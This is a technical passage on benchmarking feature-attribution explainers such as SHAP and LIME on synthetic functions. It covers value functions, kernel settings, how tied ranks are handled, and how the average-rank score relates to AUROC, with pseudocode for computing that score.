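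Handcrafted models can support such explainers. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small neural networks by choosing the weights by hand, so that each network computes a known function without training. One network returns a weighted sum of its inputs. In another, a categorical feature changes the weight of a continuous one, and in a third, the categorical feature can cancel the continuous one. Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on 2,600 rows of the same data and ran the same explainers on both kinds. They computed reference attributions by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero. The table gives the mean squared error of the attributions, first for the handcrafted network and then for the trained one.

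| | Weighted sum | Interacting features | Conflicting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.470 / 0.574 |
| LIME, plain linear fit | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.179 / 0.253 |
| LIME, lasso fit | 0.005 / 0.006 | 0.090 / 0.093 | 0.092 / 0.113 |
| Network's own prediction error | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.032 | 0.000 / 0.160 |

Attributions are worse for the trained network than for a perfect model, most of all where the network is least accurate. But on the interacting and conflicting features, most of the error occurs even with a perfect model. Someone testing only the trained network might have blamed it for this error. Part of the error probably comes from a difference in definition, since setting inputs to zero and computing Shapley values can divide an interaction differently.

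A handcrafted network can also differ internally from a trained one. DeepLIFT's error was 0.175 on the handcrafted network with conflicting features but only 0.061 on the trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the handcrafted network's gradients drop to zero when two features cancel, whereas a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons. Kernel SHAP and LIME are unaffected because they use only the model's outputs.

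Running the explainers on a trained model is closest to how people use them, and both the L2X study and Mohammadi and colleagues did this. Scoring the explainers on the true function and then on the trained model shows roughly how much of the final score is due to the model.

### Checking whether the model uses irrelevant features

The error rate, which Chen and colleagues relied on in the L2X study, is an insensitive measure of whether a model ignores the irrelevant features, because the class in their data is partly random even given all the features. In the XOR problem, a classifier that knew the true probabilities would still misclassify about 37% of instances. A network that used the irrelevant features somewhat might do only slightly worse.

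A direct check is to keep the relevant features as they are, redraw all the irrelevant ones, and measure how far the predictions move. Let $\hat f$ be the fitted model, $X_R$ the relevant features, $X_I$ the irrelevant ones and $X_I'$ a fresh draw of them. Then

$$U=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat f(X_R,X_I)-\hat f(X_R,X_I'))^2\bigr]}{2\operatorname{Var}(\hat f(X))}$$

is the total-effect index of the irrelevant features as a group, computed for the fitted model instead of the true function. It is 0 if the model ignores them and 1 if it uses nothing else. With independent features, the tester can produce $X_I'$ by shuffling the rows of the irrelevant columns. The check takes only a few thousand predictions.

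Even a small $U$ can affect the ranking. Suppose the true function is $3X_1+0.3X_2$, with 20 independent standard normal features, and the fitted model adds $0.05X_j$ for each of the 18 irrelevant features. Then $U$ is 0.5%, and the model's error is 0.5% of the true function's variance. But at an instance with $x_2=0.1$, $X_2$ has an attribution of 0.03, and each irrelevant feature has a 55% chance of a larger one, so about ten of the 18 will outrank $X_2$. If $X_1$ still comes first, the average rank is about 6.4 instead of 1.5. About 8% of instances have an $x_2$ at least this close to zero.

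It therefore also helps to check individual instances. The tester can redraw one instance's irrelevant features many times and compare the standard deviation of the predictions with the smallest attribution of a relevant feature. In this example the standard deviation is 0.21, seven times the attribution of $X_2$.

The Gaussian process of Mohammadi and colleagues is a good candidate for this check. It allows interactions among up to five features, which makes 21,699 possible terms with 20 features. For a function with four relevant features, only 15 of those terms consist entirely of relevant features. All interactions of the same order share one scale parameter, so raising the scale for one useful pair also raises it for the other 189, although the curve for an individual feature may still flatten out. The description of the synthetic experiments gives no prediction error for the fitted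 models, so readers can't tell how much of the spread in the box plots comes from the models.

Another option is to grade the explainer on model truth. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues lower one feature at a time by one of 100 steps between 0 and 1, and treat the change in the prediction as the correct attribution. This reference remains valid when the model is inaccurate, but it favours explainers that measure small changes. The gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to this reference, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. Kernel SHAP measured the effect of a much larger change, from a baseline of zero, so it could have estimated that effect correctly and still scored badly.

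### How many rows the model needs

The number of rows the model needs to find the relevant features depends on the function. The 2017 feature-selection study by Chen and colleagues illustrates this, although they applied the selectors directly to the data and used no explainers. The table shows how the selectors did on each of the study's three problems as the number of rows rose from 10 to 100. The researchers gave the number of real features to selectors that needed it as an input.

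| Problem | Real features | Best median rank | Which methods reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, one of them a spherical shell | 4 | 2.5 | Their own with fewer than 50 rows; others needed close to 100 or failed |
| Four classes, three-dimensional XOR | 3 | 2 | As above; a close relative of their own method, BAHSIC, failed |
| Additive regression | 4 | 2.5 | Several did well, their own among the best |

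In the XOR problem, no feature is informative by itself, so a method that examines features one at a time cannot identify the relevant ones, regardless of the number of rows. The additive problem was easier, but the median may also overstate performance because it can hide one missed feature out of four. An algorithm could reach the optimum without finding $X_2$, which accounts for only 4% of the variance.

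The same design works for an average-rank test. The tester fits the model to, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 rows, with fresh data each time, and plots the average rank against the number of rows. If the curve is still falling at the size chosen for the study, the result partly reflects a shortage of data. If it has levelled off above the ideal rank, more rows are unlikely to help, and the remaining gap is more likely to come from the explainer, the function or the type of model. Synthetic rows are easy to generate, so there is little reason to use a size at which the curve is still falling.

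### Which instances and which output

Mohammadi and colleagues picked the instances to explain at random from data sets of 1,000 rows, so they probably explained many of the rows they had trained on. A model can fit chance patterns in its training rows that don't appear in other data, and explaining new rows avoids this problem. The L2X study used a validation set, and *XAI-Units* used a separate test set.

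For a classifier, the tester must also choose whether to explain the probability or the score from which the model computes it, such as the log-odds. This choice can determine whether a weak feature is detectable. In the nonlinear additive problem of the L2X study, $X_3$ adds $x_3$ to the log-odds regardless of the other features, but the sine term usually pushes the probability so close to 0 or 1 that $X_3$ barely changes it. An explainer could easily separate $X_3$ from the irrelevant features if applied to the true log-odds, but if applied to the probability, it would have to rank tiny numbers.

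The choice between explaining scores and explaining probabilities can change which features are relevant. One network in *XAI-Units* has features that add the same amount to the score of every class, so they change the scores but not the probabilities. Lee and colleagues used this network to find a fault in Captum, a widely used explanation library. Captum's version of DeepLIFT applied a normalisation step to the wrong output, which gave an error of 62.9. When they applied the step to the scores, as DeepLIFT's original design specifies, the error fell to zero.

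### Value functions for SHAP-style explainers

A SHAP-style explainer needs a value function, and three are common. Let $x_S$ be the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the features whose values are unknown.

| Value function | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ |
| Marginal, also called interventional | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$, with $X_{\bar S}$ drawn without regard to $x_S$ |
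| Functional decomposition | $\sum_{T\subseteq S}f_T(x_T)$ |

The functional decomposition writes the model as a sum of terms $f_T$, one for each set of features $T$: a constant, a main effect for each feature, and an interaction for each larger set. The Shapley value then has a simple form, because the features in each term share it equally:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{f_T(x_T)}{|T|}.$$

In the earlier example, $3x_1+x_1x_2$ at the instance $(2,1)$, the terms are 6 for $x_1$ and 2 for the pair. The attributions are therefore $6+1=7$ for $x_1$ and $1$ for $x_2$, the same as before.

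With independent features, all three value functions give the same Shapley values, as Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. The known features then carry no information about the unknown ones, so the conditional and marginal expectations are equal. Each term of the decomposition averages to zero over any one of its features, so averaging over the unknown features removes every term that contains one of them and leaves the sum in the last row of the table.

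#### What correlation changes

Suppose a model returns $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$, and the two are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The marginal value function gives $X_1$ an attribution of $x_1$ and $X_2$ an attribution of zero. Under the conditional one, knowing $X_2$ helps to predict $X_1$, and the attributions are

$$\phi_1=x_1-\tfrac12\rho x_2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\rho x_2.$$

With $\rho=0.8$ and the instance $(0.8,\,1.5)$, $X_1$ gets 0.2 and $X_2$ gets 0.6. The irrelevant feature, $X_2$, ranks first even though the model is perfect and the Shapley values are exact.

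The functional decomposition also changes, because it now matters which distribution defines its terms. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe three versions that differ in this respect. One way to handle dependence, which Ferrere and colleagues study, requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features. The Gaussian process of Mohammadi and colleagues instead builds its terms from a separate density for each feature, as if the features were independent. For the model $X_1X_2$ with $\rho=0.8$, the attributions at the instance $(2,1)$ are:

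| Value function | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Conditional | 1.80 | −0.60 |
| Functional decomposition, allowing for correlation | 1.33 | −0.13 |
| Functional decomposition, treating features as independent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both features are relevant in this model, yet $X_2$ ranges from a clear contributor to one that a few spurious attributions could overtake.

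Researchers disagree about which value function to use when features are correlated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* contrasts Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who recommend the marginal value function in almost all cases, with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that it evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. The conditional value function can be better for understanding the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) cites a study of gene expression in blood cancer in which the conditional value function identified more of the true underlying variables.

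The marginal value function suits an average-rank test better than the conditional one when a formula determines which features are relevant. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that the marginal function never gives credit to a feature that has no effect on the model, whereas the conditional function may. Conditional Shapley values can therefore score worse against the formula even when they are computed correctly.

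Using the marginal value function does not fix the test if the model relies on the wrong feature. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, consider the function $X_1+X_3$ with a third feature, $X_2$, that always equals $X_3$. A model trained on such data could use $X_2$ instead of $X_3$ and make exactly the same predictions. A marginal explainer would then correctly give $X_3$ an attribution of zero. It would also have to evaluate the model on inputs where $X_2$ and $X_3$ differ, which never occur in the training data.

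Conditional Shapley values also have the practical drawback that the explainer must estimate how the unknown features depend on the known ones, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes as non-trivial. But in a synthetic test with normally distributed features, the tester knows these conditional distributions exactly and can supply them.

### The background sample and the number of coalitions

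Mohammadi and colleagues gave their explainers a background sample of 100 rows, selected by clustering, and a budget of 1,024 samples per instance.

Under the marginal value function, a feature that the model ignores has a Shapley value of zero whatever the background. For the features it does use, the background sets the baseline from which the explainer measures contributions. For example, the term $-0.5X_2^2$ in Function 1 has the attribution $-0.5(x_2^2-m)$, where $m$ is the average of $X_2^2$ in the background. With a large random sample of standard normal values, $m$ is close to 1. Cluster centres are averages of several rows, so they vary less than the rows. If their variance were 0.5, the attribution at $x_2=0.7$ would fall from 0.255 to 0.005, and $X_2$ could easily rank below an irrelevant feature.

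In the extreme case, a single row of feature means replaces the sample, as in the formula Sivill and Flach give for the marginal value function. Then $m$ is zero and the attribution is −0.245. Random rows give a better estimate of such averages than the same number of cluster centres, though small random samples vary more from draw to draw.

In Kernel SHAP, the budget is the number of coalitions, the subsets of features on which it evaluates the value function. With 20 features, 1,024 coalitions are less than 0.1% of the total, but they can account for much more of the regression weight because the weights are uneven. The 420 coalitions that contain or leave out just one or two features have 45% of the total weight, and an implementation can include them all and fill the rest of the budget by sampling from the others.

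The effect of the missing coalitions depends on the model. If the model has no interactions, the regression fits the value function perfectly, and any set of coalitions large enough to determine the coefficients gives exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP applied directly to Function 1 would therefore have no sampling error. If the model has interactions, the fit is imperfect, and the errors can give unused features nonzero attributions. Running the explainer twice on the same instances with different random seeds shows whether this affects the ranks. If it does, the tester can double the number of sampled coalitions and repeat the check.

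With the same sample budget, Kernel SHAP needs more model predictions than LIME. Kernel SHAP averages the model's output over the background rows for every coalition, so 1,024 coalitions and 100 rows require 102,400 predictions per instance. LIME needs one prediction for each altered copy, or 1,024 in all. Other studies set different budgets for the two methods. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used 1,500 copies for LIME and 25 samples for Kernel SHAP. With three features there are only eight coalitions, so 25 samples may have been enough, but they would be far too few with 20 features.

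### Settings for LIME-style explainers

#### Kernel width

LIME's kernel width determines how large a neighbourhood the linear model has to fit. Suppose the altered copies are normally distributed around the instance with standard deviation $\tau$ in each feature, and the weights are $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ with ordinary Euclidean distance. The weighted copies then behave like a normal cloud with standard deviation $s$, where $1/s^2=1/\tau^2+2/\sigma^2$. For Function 1 and a large number of copies, the fitted coefficient of $X_1$ is its average slope over this cloud,

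$$2x_1+2\pi e^{-2\pi^2s^2}\cos(2\pi x_1).$$

At the instance $x_1=0,\ x_2=1$, the coefficient of $X_2$ is −1 for any width $s$, while the coefficient of $X_1$ is 5.2 when $s=0.1$ and 0.045 when $s=0.5$. $X_1$ is the most important feature when $s=0.1$, but when $s=0.5$ a small error in the model could rank it below the irrelevant features.

To recover the sine in 20 dimensions, the tester has to draw the copies closer to the instance, because narrowing the kernel alone is not enough. With $\tau=1$ and $\sigma=1$, $s$ is still 0.58, and the coefficient of $X_1$ is below 0.01. Most copies are so far from the instance that their weights are negligible. The effective number of copies, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is about three out of 1,024, far too few for a regression with 21 coefficients.

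A width is also hard to interpret without the distance measure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report a width of 0.25 for their tabular experiments, but they use cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. For LIME, Mohammadi and colleagues report the number of copies but neither the width nor the distance measure.

#### Discretisation and the number of features reported

Some versions of LIME divide each continuous feature into bins, for example at its quartiles, and fit the linear model to indicators of whether a copy falls in the same bin as the instance. The coefficient then compares the average output inside the bin with the average outside it. For the function $x^2$ with a standard normal input, the slope at the instance $x=0.1$ is 0.2. With quartile bins, copies drawn from the same distribution as the data and a wide kernel, the coefficient is −1.14. Discretisation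 can move a feature from near the bottom of a ranking to the top, so researchers should report whether they used it.

For an average-rank test, the tester should set LIME's limit $K$ on the number of reported features to $d$ so that every feature gets its own attribution, but a lasso fit can still set small coefficients to zero. The lasso penalty can also make attributions more stable. On a network with sharp changes of slope, Lee and colleagues measured how much attributions change when the input moves slightly. For LIME with a plain linear fit, this sensitivity was 2.0 on the handcrafted network and 55.2 on the trained one, even though the trained network's prediction error was only 0.003. With the lasso, it was 2.8 on both. A tester who needs to rank all the features could try a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients without usually making them exactly zero.

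#### Coefficient or coefficient times value

Multiplying a LIME coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean turns a rate of change into something closer to a Shapley value. In the earlier example of $3x_1+x_2$ at the instance $(0.1,\,2)$, the coefficients and the Shapley values ranked the features in opposite orders. With both means zero, the products are 0.3 and 2, the same as the Shapley values. The L2X study treats the two corresponding options for gradients as separate explainers. Saliency uses the absolute gradient, and Taylor multiplies the gradient by the input.

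The product should use the distance from the mean rather than the raw value, unless the mean is zero. Otherwise a feature whose value is zero always gets zero attribution, even if that zero is important. *XAI-Units* includes a network to test this case, using the example of a patient whose heart rate is zero. Gradient times input had an error of 11.9 on the handcrafted version, whereas Kernel SHAP and LIME with a plain linear fit had no error.

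The tester should choose between the coefficient and the product before seeing the scores. The product makes more sense in a comparison with SHAP, because SHAP values also measure contributions.

### When only some explainers share a value function

Mohammadi and colleagues introduced an explainer that computes exact Shapley values for the functional decomposition of their Gaussian process. For the comparison, they modified Kernel SHAP and GP-SHAP, an earlier explainer for Gaussian processes, to use the same value function. The other SHAP-style explainers did not use this value function and relied on the 100 background rows. LIME and MAPLE, which both fit local models, do not estimate Shapley values.

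The new method and the modified Kernel SHAP are meant to produce the same numbers, so any difference in their average ranks comes from estimating those numbers instead of computing them exactly. A difference from one of the other SHAP-style explainers could also come from the background sample. All the other explainers get the same 100 background rows, but this doesn't make the comparison with the new method equal, because it takes its averages from a density for each feature and needs no background rows. The functional decomposition is also available directly only because this type of model keeps its terms separate. An explainer that treats the model as a black box would have to reconstruct those terms from predictions.

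Since the features in Functions 1 to 4 are independent, the value functions agree in theory, and the differences should come from sampling and the background. With correlated features, the explainers would estimate different quantities, and a better average rank might only mean that an explainer's definition of importance better matched the list of relevant features. Running Kernel SHAP twice on the same instances and coalitions, once with each value function, would show how much of the gap comes from the value function and the background rows it uses.

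## Ranking the attributions and averaging the ranks

For each instance, an explainer returns $d$ attributions, which the test reduces to a single number. Let $a_j(x)$ be the attribution of feature $j$ at instance $x$. If no two attributions have the same absolute value, the rank of a feature is one more than the number of features ahead of it,

$$r_j(x)=1+\#\{i:|a_i(x)|>|a_j(x)|\},$$

and the score $\bar r(x)$ is, as before, the mean of $r_j(x)$ over the set $R$ of relevant features.

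### Best, worst and chance values

The score is lowest when the relevant features take ranks 1 to $k$, whose mean is $(k+1)/2$. It is highest when they take the last $k$ ranks, $d-k+1$ to $d$, whose mean is $d-(k-1)/2$.

If an explainer orders the features at random, every feature is equally likely to get any rank from 1 to $d$. Each feature's expected rank is then $(d+1)/2$, and so is the expected mean rank of any $k$ features. This chance value is halfway between the best and worst possible scores.

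The spread around the chance value depends on $k$. A single random rank has variance $(d^2-1)/12$. Two features can't share a rank, so if one gets a low rank the other is slightly more likely to get a high one. Their covariance follows from the fact that all $d$ ranks always add up to the same total, which therefore has variance zero. This gives a covariance of $-(d+1)/12$ for each pair, and so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r)=\frac1k\left[\frac{d^2-1}{12}-(k-1)\frac{d+1}{12}\right]=\frac{(d-k)(d+1)}{12k}.$$

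The standard deviation is the square root of this. For 20 features, the values are:

| $k$ | Ideal | Chance | Worst | Standard deviation under random ordering | Probability of an ideal score by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 3.97 | 1 in 190 |
| 3 | 2 | 10.5 | 19 | 3.15 | 1 in 1,140 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 18.5 | 2.65 | 1 in 4,845 |

With two relevant features ($k=2$), nine of the 190 possible pairs of ranks have an average of 3.5 or less, so a random ordering has a 4.7% chance of scoring within 2 of the ideal 1.5. For $k=4$, the chance of scoring within 2 of the ideal is 1.1%.

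An average rank means little unless the reader also knows $d$ and $k$. In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) give the example of a mean rank of 10, which might be a strong result among a million candidates but is about what random scores would achieve among 20. They study programs that fill in missing facts in a database and are scored by the rank they give the correct answer, which is the same calculation with $k=1$.

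### The score as a count of pairs

The average rank is a count of mistakes in disguise. Sort the relevant features by rank and take the $i$-th of them. It has $i-1$ relevant features ahead of it, so if its rank is $r$, the other $r-i$ features ahead of it must be irrelevant. Adding these up over all the relevant features gives the number of pairs in which an irrelevant feature beats a relevant one:

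$$L=\sum_{j\in R}r_j-\frac{k(k+1)}{2}=k\left(\bar r-\frac{k+1}{2}\right).$$

There are $k(d-k)$ pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant feature. The proportion in which the relevant feature wins is therefore

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\frac{L}{k(d-k)}=1-\frac{\bar r-(k+1)/2}{d-k}.$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a classifier separates two classes. Here the classes are relevant and irrelevant features, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant feature ranks ahead of a randomly chosen irrelevant one. It is 1 for an ideal ranking, 0.5 on average for a random one and 0 for the worst. The number of pairs in which the relevant feature ranks ahead is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to have larger values than another.

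Suppose the two relevant features of Function 1 get ranks 1 and 6. The average rank is 3.5. No irrelevant feature is ahead of the first and four are ahead of the second, so $L=4$ out of $2\times18=36$ pairs. The AUROC is $32/36=0.889$, and the formula gives the same result:

$$1-\frac{3.5-1.5}{18}=0.889.$$

The difference between the average rank and the ideal is the number of irrelevant features ranked ahead of a relevant feature, averaged over the relevant features. A score of 4 on Function 3, where the ideal is 2.5, means that an average of 1.5 irrelevant features rank ahead of each relevant one.

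For a fixed $d$ and $k$, AUROC is a linear function of the average rank, so both scores always put explainers in the same order. Reporting both for one function adds no information, but AUROC is easier to compare across functions because its range stays the same.

### Rankings with the same average

Two relevant features have an average rank of 3.5 if their ranks are 1 and 6, 2 and 5, or 3 and 4. The table compares these three cases on two other measures. Top-$k$ recovery is the proportion of the relevant features that appear in the first $k$ places. Average precision is calculated by finding, for each relevant feature, the proportion of features from rank 1 to its own rank that are relevant, and then averaging these proportions.

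| Ranks of the relevant features | Average rank | AUROC | Top-2 recovery | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 3.5 | 0.889 | 1/2 | 0.667 |
| 2 and 5 | 3.5 | 0.889 | 1/2 | 0.450 |
| 3 and 4 | 3.5 | 0.889 | 0 | 0.417 |

Someone who reads only the top two features of each explanation would see one relevant feature in the first two cases and none in the last. The average rank is the same in all of these cases because it gives every place equal weight. A relevant feature that falls from second to third place worsens the score as much as one that falls from 19th to 20th.

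#### Top-k recovery

Top-$k$ recovery has the opposite weakness, since it ignores how far outside the top $k$ a relevant feature falls. With four relevant features, ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5 give a recovery of 3/4, and so do ranks 1, 2, 3 and 20, although the average ranks are 2.75 and 6.5. In the first case the explainer ranked an irrelevant feature just above a relevant one, while in the second it missed a relevant feature completely.

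Recovery is also coarse for a single instance. With two relevant features it can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, while the average rank has 37 possible values when $d=20$. Berrendorf and colleagues discuss the same trade-off between the mean rank and "hits at $k$", the share of test cases in which the correct answer is among the first $k$. They conclude that both are needed, since a method can do very well on hits at $k$ without a good mean rank.

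*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) illustrates how much movement a top-$k$ measure can miss. The study compared explanations before and after dividing a numerical feature, age, into bins. With three bins, the rank of age changed in 80% of the SHAP explanations and 62% of the LIME ones, yet the median overlap between the old and new top one, top three and top five features was 100%. If age were relevant and had swapped places with an irrelevant feature, the average rank would have changed by $1/k$ for each place it moved.

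Top-$k$ selections make it easy to compare an explanation with more than one list of features. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) does this for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The data had three informative features and seven redundant ones. The study compared the top three features from each explanation with the three informative features and with the forest's own ranking. When the redundant features contained little noise, LIME agreed much better with the forest's ranking than with the informative features, because the forest relied more on the redundant features. A low recovery score against the informative features would therefore not have shown that LIME had explained the forest badly.

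#### Average precision

Average precision uses the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top. It is most useful when many features are irrelevant. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) considers it as an alternative to AUROC for an experiment with 8 important and 56 unimportant features, on the grounds that AUROC is biased towards high values in such cases.

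Mistakes at the top of a ranking barely reduce the AUROC, although a random ordering averages 0.5. Suppose eight irrelevant features take the first eight places and the eight important ones take places 9 to 16. The AUROC is still 0.86, while the average precision is 0.34. The average rank is 12.5, which looks good beside the chance value of 32.5 even though the ideal is 4.5.

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) also prefers a measure of this kind, the area under the precision–recall curve, because only a few of the time points in its synthetic series matter. But the chance value of average precision changes with the number of relevant features. For 20 features, a random ordering has an expected average precision of 0.22 with two relevant features and 0.31 with four, so a tester who reports average precision should report the chance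 value too.

For Functions 1 to 4, it is reasonable to report both the average rank and top-$k$ recovery. The average rank shows how far down the list the relevant features fall, and top-$k$ recovery shows whether a user who reads only the top $k$ features would see them.

#### Order, sign and size

Like the average rank, top-$k$ recovery and average precision do not measure whether attributions have the right signs and sizes, or whether the relevant features are in the right order relative to each other. Suppose the correct attributions are 3.0 for $X_1$, −0.5 for $X_2$ and zero for every other feature. An explainer that swaps the two nonzero values still gets an ideal average rank.

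The score also does not depend on the size of the gap between the attributions of relevant and irrelevant features. Attributions of 0.031 and 0.030 for two relevant features and 0.029 for the highest-ranked irrelevant one get the same score as attributions of 5, 4 and 0.01. But if the attributions contain sampling error, the first ranking could easily change when the explainer runs again.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide a way to check this, with separate tests for the set of the top $K$ features and for the order within that set. The test for the set suits an average-rank study because, if the top $K$ features are the relevant ones, swaps among them don't affect the score. It needs an estimate of each attribution's sampling variance and compares every feature in the top $K$ with every feature outside it. If all these comparisons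 are significant at level $\alpha$, the set is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

A selection is "correct" here if the explainer would select the same features with unlimited samples, even if those features aren't relevant. The method also assumes that the attributions are independent and normally distributed. This is only approximately true for Kernel SHAP, because it estimates all the attributions from the same coalitions. In Goldwasser and Hooker's experiments, the tests remained valid and were, if anything, too cautious.

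To check signs and sizes, the tester can use the comparison with exact Shapley values described earlier.

### Mean or median

The median rank, which Chen and colleagues used in the L2X study, can hide a missed feature, as in the earlier example with ranks 1, 2, 3 and 20. It is ideal whenever just over half of the relevant features (two out of three, three out of four, or three out of five) fill the first places, wherever the others rank. When four of the 20 features are relevant, 17 of the 4,845 possible sets of ranks have an ideal median, but only one has an ideal mean.

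The median has an advantage over the mean when one of the declared features has almost no effect. If an explainer correctly gives that feature a tiny attribution, the feature's rank is close to random. Suppose the other three relevant features take the first three places and the weak one is equally likely to take any of the remaining places. Its expected rank is 12, which raises the expected mean from 2.5 to 4.5 but leaves the median at 2.5.

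The median is as insensitive to a missed strong feature as to a missed weak one. When two of the four relevant features are weak, as in Function 3, it only partly limits their effect on the score. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ take the first two places and $X_3$ and $X_4$ fall at random among the rest, the expected median is 5.2 and the expected mean is 6.5. It is better to rescale the function so that every relevant feature matters than to choose a score that leaves some of them out. The median also has no fixed relation to the number of losing pairs, so a tester can't convert it to AUROC.

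In these studies, "median" can refer to two different steps. The L2X study scores each instance by a median rank, and its box plots then mark the median and the mean of those scores across instances. The line for the mean therefore shows the mean of the median ranks.

### Ties and the order of the columns

The definition of rank at the start of this section assumes that all absolute attributions differ, but explainers often assign zero to several features. LIME does this when it limits the number of features it reports, and Goldwasser and Hooker describe this limit as the default in its Python package. Ties among irrelevant features don't affect the score, but a tie between a relevant and an irrelevant feature makes the score depend on how the code breaks it.

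The four steps that Mohammadi and colleagues give for computing the score don't include a rule for ties, so the score can depend on how the code sorts. A stable sort leaves tied items in their original order, and in Functions 1 to 4 the relevant features come first. An explainer that returns zero for every feature of every instance therefore gets a perfect score if the code uses a stable sort to order the absolute attributions from largest to smallest. It gets the worst possible score if the code sorts them from smallest to largest and then reverses the list. For Function 1, the two scores are 1.5 and 19.5.

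A less extreme case is more likely in practice. Suppose LIME reports ten of the 20 features of Function 1, with $X_1$ first and $X_2$ missing. $X_2$ then shares places 11 to 20 with nine irrelevant features. The average rank is 6 if the code ranks $X_2$ 11th and 10.5 if it ranks it 20th.

#### A precedent

This mistake has distorted published results on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as who was born where. Programs that complete these databases score every candidate answer to a question, and testers look at the rank of the correct one. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019), in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, found that the evaluation code for several neural networks put the correct answer first among tied candidates, so a network that gave every candidate the same score would have received a perfect score.

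The networks did produce many ties. In one example, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong answers had exactly the same score as the correct one. Sun and colleagues traced this to the networks' internal units, most of which were returning zero. They then reran the evaluation with the correct answer placed first, last or at random among the candidates before sorting. These are the mean ranks for the two networks with the most ties:

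| Network | Correct answer first | At random | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsE | 305 | 403 | 502 |
| ConvKB | 246 | 309 | 373 |

For ConvE, an older network with almost no ties, the mean rank was 285 whether the correct answer came first or last.

#### Averaging tied ranks

Sun and colleagues recommend breaking ties at random. Berrendorf and colleagues prefer to give each tied item the average of the ranks the group occupies, because random ranks are not always reproducible. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) describes averaging as a way to prevent overestimates. In the table above, the random results are almost exactly halfway between the other two, which is where averaging would put them.

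For the average-rank score, averaging tied ranks is the better rule. It gives exactly the expected result of random tie-breaking without adding any noise. The rank becomes

$$r_j=1+\#\{i:|a_i|>|a_j|\}+\tfrac12\,\#\{i\neq j:|a_i|=|a_j|\}.$$

The relation to AUROC still holds if each tied pair counts as half a loss. In the LIME example, $X_2$ gets rank 15.5 and the average rank is 8.25. Ties slightly reduce the standard deviation under random ordering, from 3.97 to 3.71 when ten of the 20 features are tied.

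Averaged ranks don't work as well for top-$k$ recovery. If all 20 features are tied, each has rank 10.5 and none is in the top two, so recovery is zero, whereas random tie-breaking would give 0.1 on average. The tester can get 0.1 without randomness by dividing the remaining places equally among the features tied for them. Here 20 features share two places, so each counts as one tenth of a recovered feature.

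With LIME, the tester can also avoid ties by using a ranking that Goldwasser and Hooker describe, which orders features by when they enter a lasso model as the penalty decreases. A feature with a coefficient of zero at one penalty may enter at a smaller one, which gives it a place in the ranking. Ranking by order of entry changes the definition of importance, so the tester should report it as a different explainer.

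Rounding can also turn exact ties into near ties. It may leave an irrelevant feature with an attribution of $10^{-17}$ and a relevant one with zero, and the code will then give them different ranks. The ranking routine in IMSL, a library of numerical software, has a tolerance setting for treating such values as tied, but its default is zero. Setting very small attributions to zero before ranking has a similar effect. The threshold should be far below any attribution that could matter.

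#### Shuffling the columns

Averaging tied ranks removes the effect of column order from the ranking step, but not from earlier steps. A model or explainer may give more weight to the first of two equally good columns, for example when a decision tree chooses between two equally good splits. The tester should therefore put the columns in a new random order for each data set before fitting the model.

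The pseudocode below does both. It numbers the columns from 0 and keeps track of where the relevant features have moved.

```
# before fitting the model
order    = random permutation of 0, ..., d-1
X        = X with its columns in this order
relevant = [position of j in order, for each j in relevant]

# after running the explainer on one instance
function average_rank(attributions, relevant):
    a = absolute values of attributions
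    set every a[i] below 1e-10 * max(a) to 0
    total = 0
    for j in relevant:
        ahead = number of i with a[i] > a[j]
        tied  = number of i other than j with a[i] == a[j]
        total = total + 1 + ahead + tied / 2
    return total / length(relevant)
```

Three artificial explanations are enough to check an implementation. If all attributions are zero, it should return $(d+1)/2$. If the relevant features get 1 and all others get 0, it should return $(k+1)/2$, and if these values are swapped, it should return $d-(k-1)/2$. For Function 1, the results should be 10.5, 1.5 and 19.5. The all-zero explanation is the most important because code that breaks ties by column number can pass the other two.

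## Summarising the scores over instances and repeats

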